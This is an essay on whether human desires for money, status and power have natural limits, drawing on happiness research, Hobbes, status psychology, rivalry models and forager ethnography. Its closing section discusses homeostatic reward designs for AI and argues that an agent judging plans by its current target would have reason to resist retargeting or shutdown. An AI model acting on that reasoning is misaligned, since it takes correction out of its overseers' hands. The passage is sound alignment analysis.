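These findings do not show that a pay rise makes a person happier. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the 2023 paper compares people with different incomes, who may also differ in many other ways. The least happy 15% at one income are also different kinds of people from the least happy 15% at another, so the results do not show how money affects a fixed group of unhappy people.

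Lottery wins offer a better test, because chance decides who gets the money. A 1978 study found that 22 winners, who had won about $480,000 on average, were no happier than their neighbours, but the sample was too small to detect a modest benefit. In 2007 Gardner and Oswald studied 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average. The winners were under more mental stress in the year they won, but slightly better off psychologically two years later.

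### What a logarithm implies about work

In Killingsworth's data, average happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with the same small gain in happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues report a difference of about five points on a 100-point scale between typical people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Those incomes are just over four doublings apart, so each doubling goes with a gain of about 1.2 points. The first doubling takes an extra $15,000 a year and the last takes an extra $125,000. The gain per dollar therefore shrinks greatly as income rises, but average happiness keeps rising throughout the range that researchers have measured well.

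The same curve shows why people need not work less when their pay rises. Suppose happiness equals 10 times the natural logarithm of weekly income. Someone who works 40 hours at $20 an hour can add a 41st hour, which raises income by 2.5% and happiness by about 0.25. Someone who works 40 hours at $200 an hour gets the same increases from a 41st hour, because each dollar adds a tenth as much happiness but the hour brings in ten times as many dollars. If both find the work equally tiring, they will stop at the same point. This holds only when income comes from work, since an extra hour adds a much smaller percentage to the income of someone who lives comfortably on investments.

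Working hours have fallen slowly. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would let people work far less within a century. Chicago Booth Review reports that American output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. At 2012 productivity, a worker could have matched the annual output of 1950 in fewer than 500 hours. These figures fit the logarithmic curve, but many employees cannot choose their hours, and people may have come to expect more.

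In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, Killingsworth argues that rich people would eventually stop pursuing higher incomes if the gains in happiness ran out. The overearning experiments are a reason to doubt this, because participants kept working for chocolates they would never eat. The fact that people keep pursuing money is therefore weak evidence that it is still making them happier.

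Working to earn more money can also leave people less time to enjoy it. Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier, but Not at Work* describes a study in which Killingsworth followed nearly 30,000 employed Americans. Higher earners were happier than others outside work but generally not during it, and they tended to work longer hours.

### Standards that rise with income

People also get used to having more. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) reviews a debate that Easterlin began in 1974. At any one time, richer people and richer countries are happier on average, but over the long run, countries with faster economic growth do not seem to gain happiness faster. In data on up to 123 countries, even the largest estimate implied that an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Nigeria's output per person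 more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell.

Easterlin's explanation is that people judge their income against a standard, which rises as they get used to what they have and as the incomes of the people around them rise. Comparing themselves with others makes money partly a positional good. In homeostatic terms, the standard is a setpoint that moves upward.

The income a person considers enough can rise with their earnings and still be within reach. Suppose it is always $50,000 plus half of what they currently earn. On $60,000 they want $80,000, and on $80,000 they want $90,000, but on $100,000 they want exactly what they have. If they instead always want 20% more than they earn, they will never reach their target. The outcome depends on how steeply the target rises with income, just as the steepness of the relationship matters for appetite and body weight.

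We cannot tell from Easterlin's evidence how steep the rise is, partly because the paradox is in dispute. Happiness rises and falls with the economy over a few years, and critics who count these swings find a stronger link with growth than Easterlin did. The results also depend on how researchers treat 13 countries, most of them formerly communist, where the data begin after a collapse, because happiness and income recovered together there. Growth can also bring pollution, congestion and a loss of trust, which could hold happiness down even if nobody's standards changed. O'Connor thinks all of these probably play some part.

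### What millionaires think they need

Very wealthy people offer a more direct test. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* describes how Killingsworth compared more than 33,000 American workers with two wealthy groups from earlier studies. People with low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 on a 7-point scale, while the wealthy groups rated theirs close to 6. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that Killingsworth also found millionaires and billionaires to be significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. But the figures come from separate surveys, and people who agree to answer questions about their fortunes may be unusually content.

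Among millionaires, wealth makes little difference to happiness. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) analysed two surveys of just over 2,000 millionaires each, covering 17 countries. In one survey, only people worth $10 million or more were happier than those worth $1–1.9 million, and the wealth groups' average happiness ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10. In the other, the advantage was similarly small and began at $8 million. People who had earned their money were slightly happier than those who had inherited it or married into it, perhaps because earning it made them happier or because happier people earn more.

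In the $10 million survey that Donnelly and colleagues report, millionaires who had not already rated their happiness at 10 also said how much more wealth would raise it by one point. The most common specific answers were twice as much (22.3%) and 50% more (18.4%). Those who rated their happiness at 8 or lower and thought that money could help then said how much they would need to reach 10.

| Wealth needed for a happiness of 10 | Share of those asked |
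|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 26.8% |
| Five times as much | 24.5% |
| Twice as much | 23.2% |

People at every level of wealth gave the same pattern of answers. Someone with $1.5 million who thinks they need twice as much wants $3 million, and someone with $10 million who gives the same answer wants $20 million. This pattern is consistent with a target that rises as fast as wealth, but does not prove it, because the survey did not follow the same people as they grew richer. The pattern would also appear if people's standards never changed and happiness depended on the logarithm of wealth, since the same gain in happiness would then always require the same percentage increase in wealth.

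Many of these millionaires were probably too optimistic. Some expected twice the money to make them a full point happier, which is about three times the largest difference in average happiness between any two wealth groups in the survey.

The most common answer to the one-point question, given by 36.8% of respondents, was that no increase in wealth would change their happiness. Some presumably felt they had enough. Others may have been unhappy for reasons money could not fix, or may have thought only an unrealistic sum would help. The survey had no follow-up question to distinguish these reasons.

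## Status and power

How much money millionaires consider enough may rise as they get richer. With status and power, the amount a person considers enough can also rise when someone else gets ahead. Rank is the clearest example of a positional good, one whose value depends on having more of it than others, so a person who was satisfied can fall short when others gain, even if they have lost nothing themselves.

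### Hobbes on "power after power"

The best-known argument that people seek power without limit comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan*. In the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, he says everyone has a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only at death. Greed is only part of the cause, he thinks, because some people who could be content with moderate power need more to be sure of keeping what they have.

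The reasoning starts from the idea that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. Anyone who farms good land must therefore expect others to come and take it, and the attackers then face the same danger from someone else. Where no government keeps order, the safest course is to strike first and keep subduing people until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake. Neighbours who might otherwise be glad to live "within modest bounds" then have to expand too, because they could not survive for long by defence alone.

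In this argument, power is an instrumental goal. The cautious neighbour seeks it only to be safe, just as the creature collected coins only to meet a fixed need. But a coin buys the same meal whatever other people own, whereas Hobbes holds that no fixed number of defenders is enough for safety. A group has enough when its enemy has no advantage so obvious that it would be tempted to attack. The need for safety can therefore be met, but the amount of power required depends on the enemy.

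Hobbes also claims that kings who have secured themselves at home and abroad develop new desires, which the need for safety does not explain. Some want fame through fresh conquests, while others want pleasure or admiration. He describes happiness as a continual movement from one desire to the next. But a king who turns from conquest to pleasure has lost interest in conquering more, so the examples support endless desire better than they support an endless desire for power.

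### Respect, fear and control

Hobbes counts riches, honour and command as forms of power, but psychologists now separate them. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. People give status to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. Power is control over resources or punishments, which lets a person influence others whether they agree or not. A supervisor who got the job through family connections may have power but no status. Dominance is rank gained by frightening people.

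Status is harder to pursue without restraint than power or dominance, because other people can withhold it. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) compared rival theories of how people earn status. The results favoured competence and gave little support to force.

### How modest wishes can produce a race

Suppose two rivals each start with a strength of 100 and take turns building up until they are 10% ahead of the other. The first goes to 110, the second to 121, and then the first to 133. After ten moves the leader is at about 259, and after twenty at about 673. Neither wants more than a 10% lead. Each is satisfied after its own move and starts again only because the other has overtaken it. Both have a working drive with a setpoint, but the setpoint is 110% of the other's strength.

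Anderson and colleagues retell a small case that Carolyn and Muzafer Sherif observed among a company's vice presidents. All started with identical offices, each with a one-pen desk set. One moved up to a two-pen set, and within four days they all had three-pen sets.

Whether a race begins depends on what both rivals want. In the table, both start at 100 and take turns, and the more ambitious rival goes first.

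| First rival's target | Second rival's target | Leader after ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 110% of the other | 110% of the other | 259, still rising |
| 110% of the other | 95% of the other | 131, still rising |
| 110% of the other | 90% of the other | 110, and the race ended after one move |

The race continues if the two targets multiply to more than 100%. In the second row the product is 104.5%, so one ambitious rival keeps the other competing, even though the other would accept being slightly weaker, much as Hobbes feared. In the third row the product is 99%, so both rivals are soon content.

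Fear can drive a race even when neither rival wants to be stronger than the other. Suppose each would accept 95% of the other's strength but overestimates that strength by 20%. Each then aims for 114% of what the other really has, and the race is faster than the one in the first row.

The resources a race uses up can end it, though perhaps very late. Suppose each unit of strength takes 1 unit of resources and holding the lead is worth 50. Suppose also that the rivals in the first row compare that 50 only with what their next move would take. The eleventh move takes 49.5 and the twelfth would take 54.5, so they stop after eleven. By then they have used about 345 between them to compete for a lead worth 50.

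An absolute ceiling can stop two rivals without satisfying either. If strength cannot exceed 200, both rivals reach that limit by the ninth move, and neither has the lead it wanted. Rank within a group also has a ceiling, since nobody can rise above first place, but whoever is first may have to do more and more to stay there. A race also ends when one side can't keep up, at least until the winner meets a new rival.

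Both sides could avoid the expense by making an agreement, but each could gain by breaking it. Hobbes thought promises were worthless without someone to enforce them, and wanted everyone to hand their power to a sovereign who could punish those who broke the peace. This protects subjects from one another, but kings have no sovereign above them to keep the peace between them. Hobbes compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other.

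### Evidence that people want status

In their review, Anderson and colleagues ask whether the desire for status is fundamental. They set four conditions: having status must affect long-term wellbeing and health, the desire for status must drive many kinds of behaviour, people must want status for more than what it brings them, and the desire must appear across cultures, ages and personalities. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four.

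In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status were about 0.45 standard deviations higher in wellbeing. Socioeconomic status, which includes income and education, was much more weakly related to self-esteem, with a correlation of only 0.08 across 446 samples with more than 300,000 people. When business students moved from university to work, those who gained status became happier and those who lost it became less happy. Status also seems to affect infection. When researchers exposed 106 people to a cold virus, those who ranked themselves lower in their community were more likely to fall ill.

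The evidence in the review is mostly against the view of some psychologists that people want status only because they want others to accept them. If they are right, a satiable need for company might also limit the pursuit of rank. Among pupils in grades 7 to 11, classmates' ratings of a pupil's status predicted that pupil's self-esteem and depression, even after allowing for how much the classmates liked the pupil. In an experiment, Leary, Cottrell and Phillips gave participants false feedback about how many group members wanted them as a leader and how many wanted them in the group at all. Each kind of feedback affected self-esteem separately.

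However, a desire can be fundamental without being unlimited. Hunger would meet the same four conditions, but a meal ends it. Anderson and colleagues also left out studies of power and dominance, so their review is only indirect evidence about the kings and conquerors Hobbes describes.

### Wanting more than others have

Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tested whether people want high status or higher status than those around them. They brought students into the laboratory in groups of five and falsely told each of the 226 participants that the group had rated their status as either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the others had averaged either 4 or 6. Participants felt better when their own rating was high, and also when the others' ratings were low. Each effect explained roughly 6% of the variation in wellbeing. Participants felt no better when everyone in their group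 had a 6 than when everyone had a 4.

Anderson and Hildreth take this to mean that participants did not care at all about their absolute status. That seems too strong, because a good rating from strangers who have seen only a few questionnaire scores means little except as a comparison. The difference between being the only one with a 6 and having a 6 when everyone else did too also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

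In their second study, 715 people online chose between two imaginary groups. In the first, the participant's status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In the second, the others would average 4, but most participants would also have lower status themselves. When their own status was 5 in both groups, 75% chose the second. That share fell to 53% when their status in the second group was 4.08, and to 27% when it was 3.33.

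A simple formula turns these choices into a measure of how much people care about comparison:

value = own status ÷ (others' average status)^γ

Only a person's own level matters if γ is 0, and only the ratio matters if it is 1. The average estimate of γ was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.56).

This number affects whether a race for status ever ends. Suppose two rivals start at 100, and each wants a position worth 10% more to it than the one it started with. If γ is 1, this is the same as the first race, which never ends. If γ is 0.52, the first rival goes to 110 and the second to about 116, and both eventually level off at about 122, because each responds to the other's rise with one only about half as large. The laboratory result implies a γ close to 1, and the survey implies about half that. The survey result may be lower because people didn't like to appear competitive, as Anderson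 and Hildreth suggest. Nobody in either study had to give up anything real for status.

### Does gaining status satisfy the wish for it?

Research by Wang, Jetten and Steffens, which the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes, found that people of higher social class wanted wealth and status more than people of lower class did. If the desire for status worked like hunger, the people with least would want it most. In experiments, leading people to see themselves as upper-class also strengthened the desire. A proposed explanation is that richer people define themselves more by their wealth, which drives them to seek more.

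But class is not the same as respect, and poorer people may say they want less because they expect less. The desire for status also depends on a person's surroundings. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) found in experiments with 321 and 596 participants that economic inequality increases the desire for wealth and status. *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status, reveals global study* (Lubag, 2024) reports that this happened across social classes. If being ahead matters more where the gaps are wide, growing inequality could make a person want more status even if their own position stayed the same.

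A better test follows the same people over time. *Ego, Elevation, and Exclusion* (Jordan and Mahadevan, 2026) surveyed 528 students at a Canadian university up to three times, two weeks apart. On a five-point scale, the students' average sense of how much others respected them rose slightly, from 3.17 to 3.26. Their average desire for status barely changed, from 3.11 to 3.08.

The study also found hints of a loop in which feeling respected might lead people to want more status. When students felt more respected than usual, they later scored higher on antagonistic narcissism, which includes a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. When they scored higher than usual on this trait, they later wanted status more. But these two links come from separate analyses, and no other measure of narcissism showed both. Jordan and Mahadevan did not test whether gaining respect leads directly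 to wanting more of it.

Even if the loop is real, its effects need not grow without limit. If each of its two links passed on a tenth of a change, about the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, only a hundredth of the original change would remain after one trip around the loop.

### Turning down a higher position

Some people seem not to want to stand above others. In Anderson and Hildreth's survey, some people chose between two groups in which they would have the same status, and a quarter of them chose the one where everyone else ranked higher. Only about 100 people faced this choice. Some of that quarter may have wanted to belong to a well-respected group, and others may have answered carelessly.

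Studies that Anderson published with other colleagues in 2012 also looked at when people prefer lower status. Anderson and Hildreth object that those studies measured the positions people felt obliged to take, not the ones they wanted. The distinction is fair, but feeling obliged can still limit how far people pursue rank.

People may also hold back because open ambition can backfire. *Be careful what you wish for* (Choi and Anderson, 2024) reports five preregistered studies with 1,811 participants in total. In the first, 164 workers each rated three coworkers. A coworker whose apparent desire for status was one standard deviation higher received about 0.12 standard deviations less status. A direct replication with 352 workers found a similar penalty (0.14), which was larger for women (0.25) than for men (0.09). The main reason seems to be that ambitious coworkers looked more selfish. In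 the other three studies, participants gave an imaginary person less status when that person was described as wanting it. This makes it more likely that the perceived ambition itself causes the penalty.

The effect among real coworkers is small, so it would restrain most people only slightly, although some small societies keep anyone who seems to want authority from holding it. The effect also gives people who want status a reason to hide it, so someone who refuses status may still want it. None of these studies offered anyone control over money, jobs or punishments, so they show how people respond to offers of respect, not power.

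### Does status have a setpoint?

Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) describe sociometer theory, in which self-esteem is a gauge of how far other people include us. Exclusion lowers it and prompts us to try to regain acceptance, much as falling blood sugar prompts an animal to eat. Their own hierometer theory holds that self-esteem also tracks status and helps people decide how hard to compete for it. Jordan and Mahadevan explain that a rise in status raises self-esteem and makes people more assertive, which can raise their status further, while a fall makes them hold back. Both responses move people further from where they started, whereas a setpoint would bring them back.

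Some evidence suggests that people defend the status they already have. *The disproportion of crowd wisdom*, a study of reviewers on the website Yelp, cites research in which people put more effort into keeping status than into gaining it. Similarly, the body seems to resist weight loss more strongly than weight gain. The finding about status is consistent with a setpoint that rises with each promotion, but also with a simple dislike of losing things.

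The behaviour of people with low status is harder to explain if the desire for status works like hunger. Anderson and colleagues review studies in which people who habitually defer to others are more often depressed and anxious. One theory is that depression helps them withdraw from a competition they are losing. A starving animal eventually becomes too weak to look for food, but it does not normally stop wanting it because other animals have more.

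In another 2018 paper by Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, people who believed they had high status had better psychological health, and people who wanted high status had worse. The link between perceived status and health did not depend on how much status a person wanted. If status satisfied people as food does, having more should help only until they had as much as they wanted. But these results are correlations, and people in good psychological health may be more likely to believe that others respect them.

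## Societies that limit accumulation and societies that reward it

People accumulate far more in some societies than in others, though their bodies differ little. Some hunter-gatherers own no more than they can carry and mock anyone who boasts, while their herding neighbours pass livestock and authority from father to son. Hunger and thirst can't explain the contrast, because both peoples have them. Either societies teach their members to want different amounts, or they differ in how far they let people act on similar wants.

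### Aristotle on household stores and coins

In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that a household needs only a limited amount of property, because food, clothes and tools are instruments for living well and no craft needs unlimited instruments. A doctor aims at as much health as possible, but that aim limits how much medicine is useful.

Barter stays within this limit, because people who swap wine for corn stop when they have the corn they lacked. Coins came into use because goods are awkward to carry over long distances, and trade for profit followed. People who trade for profit seek wealth itself, so they have no further purpose that determines when they have enough. Aristotle considered lending at interest the most unnatural kind of trade, because it uses money only to make more money.

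This is an early account of an instrumental goal becoming an end in itself, but it underrates uncertainty. A prudent household, like an animal storing food for the winter, may want much more than it expects to use.

Aristotle blamed people's desires as well as coins for the unlimited pursuit of wealth. He thought that people who care only about living, and not about living well, already have unlimited desires and so want unlimited means of satisfying them. Money then gives them something they can pursue forever.

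### Durkheim on the need for a social limit

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *Suicide* (1897) that an animal wants nothing more once it has replaced what its body has used. People can always imagine a more comfortable life, and Durkheim found nothing in the human body or mind that fixes how much comfort is enough. He wrote that the capacity to want, if left to the individual, is "an insatiable and bottomless abyss".

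The limit therefore has to come from an authority that people respect. In Durkheim's account, public opinion sets a rough ceiling on how well a labourer, a clerk or a rich man may live. The ceiling rises as a society grows richer, but at any given time most people accept theirs and are fairly content. A sudden boom upsets these ceilings before new ones can form. Durkheim called this loss of rules anomie, and used it to explain why suicides rise in booms as well as in slumps.

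Durkheim also pointed out that the French departments with the highest suicide rates had about three times as many people living on independent means as those with the lowest. Figures for whole departments can't show that the rich were the ones killing themselves, let alone that they did so because their wants were unlimited. His claim that poverty teaches restraint also fits badly with the 33-country survey, in which unlimited wants were no more common in rich countries than in poor ones.

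He also overstates how much animals restrain themselves, given the rats that pressed a pedal for 26 hours. But those rats support his reasoning in one respect, because much of what money buys, like the reward they were pressing for, has no bodily stop signal.

### Foragers who stored little

If society can set the limit, some societies should have kept wants low for generations. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *The Original Affluent Society* (1972) that hunter-gatherers had done so. He claimed that they easily satisfied all their material wants, while modern people struggle to close the gap between unlimited wants and insufficient means.

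Much of the evidence came from Richard Lee's work with the !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi, a San people of the Kalahari. *How Much Is Enough* (Hawkes, 1985) gives Lee's estimate that they needed only 12 to 19 hours a week to feed themselves. That figure left out processing and cooking, which brought the total to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women, according to *original affluent society* (kellychang2713, 2022), a blog copy of an encyclopedia article.

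It is also doubtful that the !Kung had all they wanted. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"* reanalysed food and energy data from the 1960s and concluded that the group's nutrition and health were precarious at best. *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* links the new interest in foragers partly to the cultural climate of the 1960s. People who stop looking for food while they are still short of it have not reached a setpoint, so something else must limit their work.

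Sharing may explain why some hunters stop work early. Suppose a hunter brings in 2 kilograms of meat per hour and divides it equally among a camp of 20. Each extra hour adds only 100 grams to the hunter's own meals. The hunter might well stop while still wanting more meat, because the extra work mostly feeds other people. In *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, Hawkes (1993) found no support among the !Kung, Ache or Hadza for the popular idea that hunters share as insurance against bad luck. She proposes instead that hunters share because refusing would leave them worse off.

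Possessions also have a practical limit. In 1982 the anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished immediate-return societies, where people use what they get almost at once, from delayed-return societies, where people put work into things they benefit from later, such as beehives or stored food, and hold rights over them. The P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* describes how the Yaka of central Africa eat most of their food on the day they get it, so nobody can gain power by withholding supplies. People who move camp every few weeks also have to carry whatever they own, so they would have few possessions whether their wants were small or endless.

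### Ridicule, demands and expulsion

Woodburn held that people in these societies have to assert equality, and that it does not simply follow from nobody having much. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines 666 paragraphs from an archive of ethnographies for the methods people use to do this. The paragraphs cover three immediate-return peoples (the Mbuti, Hadza and San) and one with more delayed returns, the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. The table gives the share of relevant paragraphs that mention each of three methods.

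| People | Relevant paragraphs | Moving away | Sharing and gifts | Enforcing social norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 160 | 24% | 24% | 72% |
| Hadza | 33 | 48% | 30% | 48% |
| San | 307 | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| Okiek | 43 | 5% | 19% | 30% |

These percentages partly reflect what anthropologists chose to write about, and the Okiek figure for moving away comes from just two paragraphs. But the direction fits Woodburn's theory. Okiek families own hives and livestock and control rights to the honey on their land, so they can't walk away from someone overbearing as easily.

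Enforcement usually starts gently. San hunters play down the size of their kill, because boasting invites mockery. The Mbuti ridicule an offender with growing exaggeration until even the offender laughs. People who keep food to themselves face repeated demands to share and a reputation for stinginess, and the Mbuti may deny an antisocial person a share of the meat. If someone tries to give orders, others may ignore them or move to another camp. Among the Hadza, every man has poisoned arrows, which makes bullying dangerous. Groups rarely expel anyone, and the threat of expulsion is often enough to change a person's behavior.

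For *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) took notes on 308 conversations during eight weeks in 1974 and six weeks in 1996–97. More than half (171) included criticism of someone, and only 22 included praise. People praised generosity only once, perhaps because thanking a giver implies a debt.

Of the 235 complaints in these conversations, 29 concerned "big-shot" behaviour, and at least three people joined in each time. Two men who kept acting like big shots after some joking soon faced harsh criticism. People refused to share meat with one of them, and he left for a few weeks. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat away. Across all complaints, 2% of the criticism involved violence and two cases ended in ostracism.

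But the most common result, in 39% of cases, was no visible response from the target, and Wiessner estimates that only a third of these targets later changed their behaviour. The Ju/'hoansi's rules limited stinginess and self-importance more than wealth itself. They accepted that some people would own more than others once they had met their obligations, and they told anyone who complained out of pure jealousy to be quiet.

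In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (2000) uses behaviour of this kind to argue that people are innately disposed to compete for rank, as chimpanzees are, and that bands stay equal only because the majority deliberately holds down anyone who tries to dominate. If mockery and disobedience fail, the group may expel, beat or, in rare cases, kill the offender. The desire for dominance remains, but a coalition of people who dislike being dominated restrains it.

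Foraging does not always produce such coalitions. Thomson and colleagues picked African groups because these groups were among the most egalitarian known. In their first search, which was worldwide, the paragraphs they sampled described hierarchy more often than equality. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) also questions the old assumption that equality among modern foragers must have been innate in early human ancestors.

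### Storage and inheritance

Whether a society limits or rewards accumulation depends largely on whether its people have something worth storing and passing on. *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers* (Smith, Hill and colleagues, 2010) separates small, mobile groups from larger, settled ones with hereditary rank, because the difference affects how wealth passes between generations. A comparison by Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2009), which Thomson and colleagues cite, found that hunter-gatherers inherit less than people in other kinds of societies, especially less material wealth.

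The Hadza and their Datoga neighbours share territory, trade and intermarry, but they differ greatly in how they handle wealth and leadership. Hadza camps have no chiefs with power to command, and people share food widely. Among the Datoga, who keep livestock, property stays in families and first-born sons of household heads inherit leadership. Poorer Datoga households are also less well nourished.

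Inherited inequality need not come from unlimited wants. Suppose luck typically puts each generation of a family 10 cattle above or below the average, and children also keep a fraction β of their parents' advantage or disadvantage. After many generations, the typical distance from the average settles at:

typical gap = 10 ÷ √(1 − β²)

If β is 0.2, the gap is 10.2 cattle, hardly more than luck alone produces. If β is 0.9, the gap is 22.9 cattle. If children inherit the whole difference, so that β is 1, the gap keeps growing and reaches 50 cattle after 25 generations. Nobody in this example wants more than anyone else or works harder to get it, so a society can become steadily more unequal even when everyone's wants are modest.

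Settling down often brings hierarchy. Thomson and colleagues describe !Kung groups that stopped moving, came to rely on stored food, and developed central leaders and differences in wealth. When the Lanoh, forager-traders in Malaysia, resettled in larger communities, competition for leadership grew and elders gained more control over younger people. Boehm thinks hierarchy can return quickly because people never lost the disposition for it.

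Farming and land ownership do not make this inevitable. The Tsimane of Bolivia grow crops and move less than foragers, but they make community decisions by consensus and penalise people who are stingy or put themselves forward.

### Workers who mowed less for higher pay

Some people did not try to earn more even when they had the chance and no one was stopping them. Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, describes farm employers who raised the pay per acre to speed up the harvest. A man who earned 1 mark per acre mowed 2½ acres a day. When the rate rose to 1¼ marks, he could easily have mowed 3 acres and earned 3¾ marks, but he mowed only 2 acres and earned his usual 2½ marks.

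Max Weber, a German sociologist, thought that people do not "by nature" want to earn more and more, but want to live as they are used to living. He called this attitude traditionalism. It amounts to the daily income target that researchers looked for among taxi drivers and mostly failed to find.

The mower is an illustration, so the example can't show how common such men were. He may also have turned down the extra money because he had little to spend it on, or because he found a third acre exhausting. But Weber reports that employers met this response "with surprising frequency", and that many tried cutting wages instead, so that people had to work harder for the same income. That worked badly for skilled jobs, because poorly paid workers were careless and badly fed ones were weak.

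Weber considered greed as old as human history. He thought capitalism was new in treating steady, disciplined earning as a duty. People had to learn to see work as a calling, an end in itself, and he thought Protestant religion had taught them. As evidence, he cited German employers' complaints that higher piece rates did not change the habits of young women workers, except those with a strict religious upbringing, especially Pietists.

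Competition spread the new behaviour to people who did not share the attitude. Weber describes textile merchants who bought cloth from peasant weavers, worked perhaps five or six hours a day and spent a long time at the tavern. Then a young man from one of these families began to supervise his weavers closely, visit customers himself, cut prices and reinvest his profits. His rivals had to do the same or go out of business. Like Hobbes's peaceful neighbours, even a merchant who wanted only a comfortable living now had to keep expanding his business to secure it.

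### Does culture create wants or release them?

Weber's mower is good evidence that culture creates unlimited wants. He could have earned 50% more than usual, and no campmates were waiting to demand a share. If he wanted unlimited money, it is hard to see what stopped him. Someone who thinks culture only removes checks on wants people already have could reply that the mower had absorbed his neighbours' idea of a proper income so thoroughly that they no longer needed to enforce it. Durkheim would probably have agreed. But a purely internal check is very hard to distinguish from a modest want.

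Levelling is better evidence that the wants come before the culture. The Ju/'hoansi had to mock big shots repeatedly, even though the adults they mocked had heard such mockery all their lives. They would not have needed to do this if no one had tried to become a big shot.

This does not show that most people want to rise, or that anyone wants to rise without limit. If only 8% of adults had unlimited wants, the lowest share in any country in the 33-country survey, a camp of 20 adults would still have about a four-in-five chance of including at least one of them. The others would need a way to restrain that person even if their own wants were modest. In Wiessner's data, people considered strong were criticized about twice as often as average people, which suggests that the pressure to rise varies from person to person. The groups also punish people for taking slightly too much, so there is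 no way to tell from a reprimand where the offender would have stopped.

The return of hierarchy after settlement seems to support the same view, but settlement changes too many things at once to be clear evidence. Once settled, people can store food, they see new goods for sale and meet richer neighbours, and they find it harder to leave. Any of these changes could create new wants as well as weaken the old checks on accumulation.

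Timing would help to separate the two explanations. If the wants are already there, adults who grew up with levelling should start to accumulate as soon as they can do so without interference. If people have to learn the wants, adults should change slowly and their children should change more. Researchers could offer people in one such society a way to save that neighbours can't see or demand, without advertising anything new to buy, and track how much they save. They could also introduce new goods to another community while its sharing rules stay in force. Growing savings in the first group would suggest that the wants were already there, while growing private desires in the second would suggest that people had learned them. To show that either kind of want is unbounded, researchers would have to find that people kept saving well after they had covered bad seasons, old age and their obligations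 to kin.

The Ju/'hoansi have already lived through a rough version of the second experiment. In the mid-1970s they got at least 90% of their subsistence from hunting and gathering. By the 1990s they lived in permanent villages and got about 70% from wages, craft sales, pensions and government rations. They criticized drunkenness more and neglect of kin less, but Wiessner found that who punished whom, and how, had hardly changed. These checks on one another had lasted through two decades of contact with money, long enough for a new generation to grow up with both.

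## Artificial agents given homeostatic goals

Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often worry about a system that maximises a single quantity. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses everything it can reach to make as many paperclips as possible. Animals look like a safer model because they have many needs and usually stop pursuing each one once it is met. Some researchers therefore propose giving AI several satiable goals instead of one endless goal. Animals and people matter to this debate because they are the best available examples of how creatures with satiable drives behave.

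### The case for several bounded goals

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, sets out the proposal in detail. The agent has a target for each goal and loses reward for missing it in either direction:

reward = −[w₁ × (target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂ × (target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

Each weight w reflects how important its goal is. The reward is at most zero, which the agent gets when every quantity is at its target. Keramati and Gutkin's formula rewards a fall in drive, while this one penalises the gap for as long as it lasts. For an agent that discounts the future, the two formulas favour the same plans if the drive has the same shape as the penalty.

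Because the formula squares each gap, the agent reduces the largest one first. Suppose food is 6 units short, water is 2 units short and both weights are 1. One unit of food lowers the food penalty by 11, from 36 to 25, while one unit of water lowers the water penalty by only 3, from 4 to 1. The agent eats until the two gaps are similar, then divides its efforts between food and water. Eating past the target lowers its reward, so extra food can never make up for missing water. If the reward were the total amount of food and water, the agent could do best by collecting whichever was easier to get and ignoring the other.

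Pihlakas expects that a homeostatic agent asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then rest. It would have little reason to go to extremes for any one goal, because that would pull it away from its other goals. Pihlakas also expects that it would have little reason to stop people from changing its targets or switching it off.

The last of these doesn't follow from satiation. Thirst is satiable, but a thirsty animal still won't willingly give up its water. Similarly, an agent that judges its plans by a current target of 100 will expect to miss that target if someone changes it to 50, so it has a reason to resist the change. Pihlakas assumes that the agent treats its targets as open to change, but designers would have to build that in separately.

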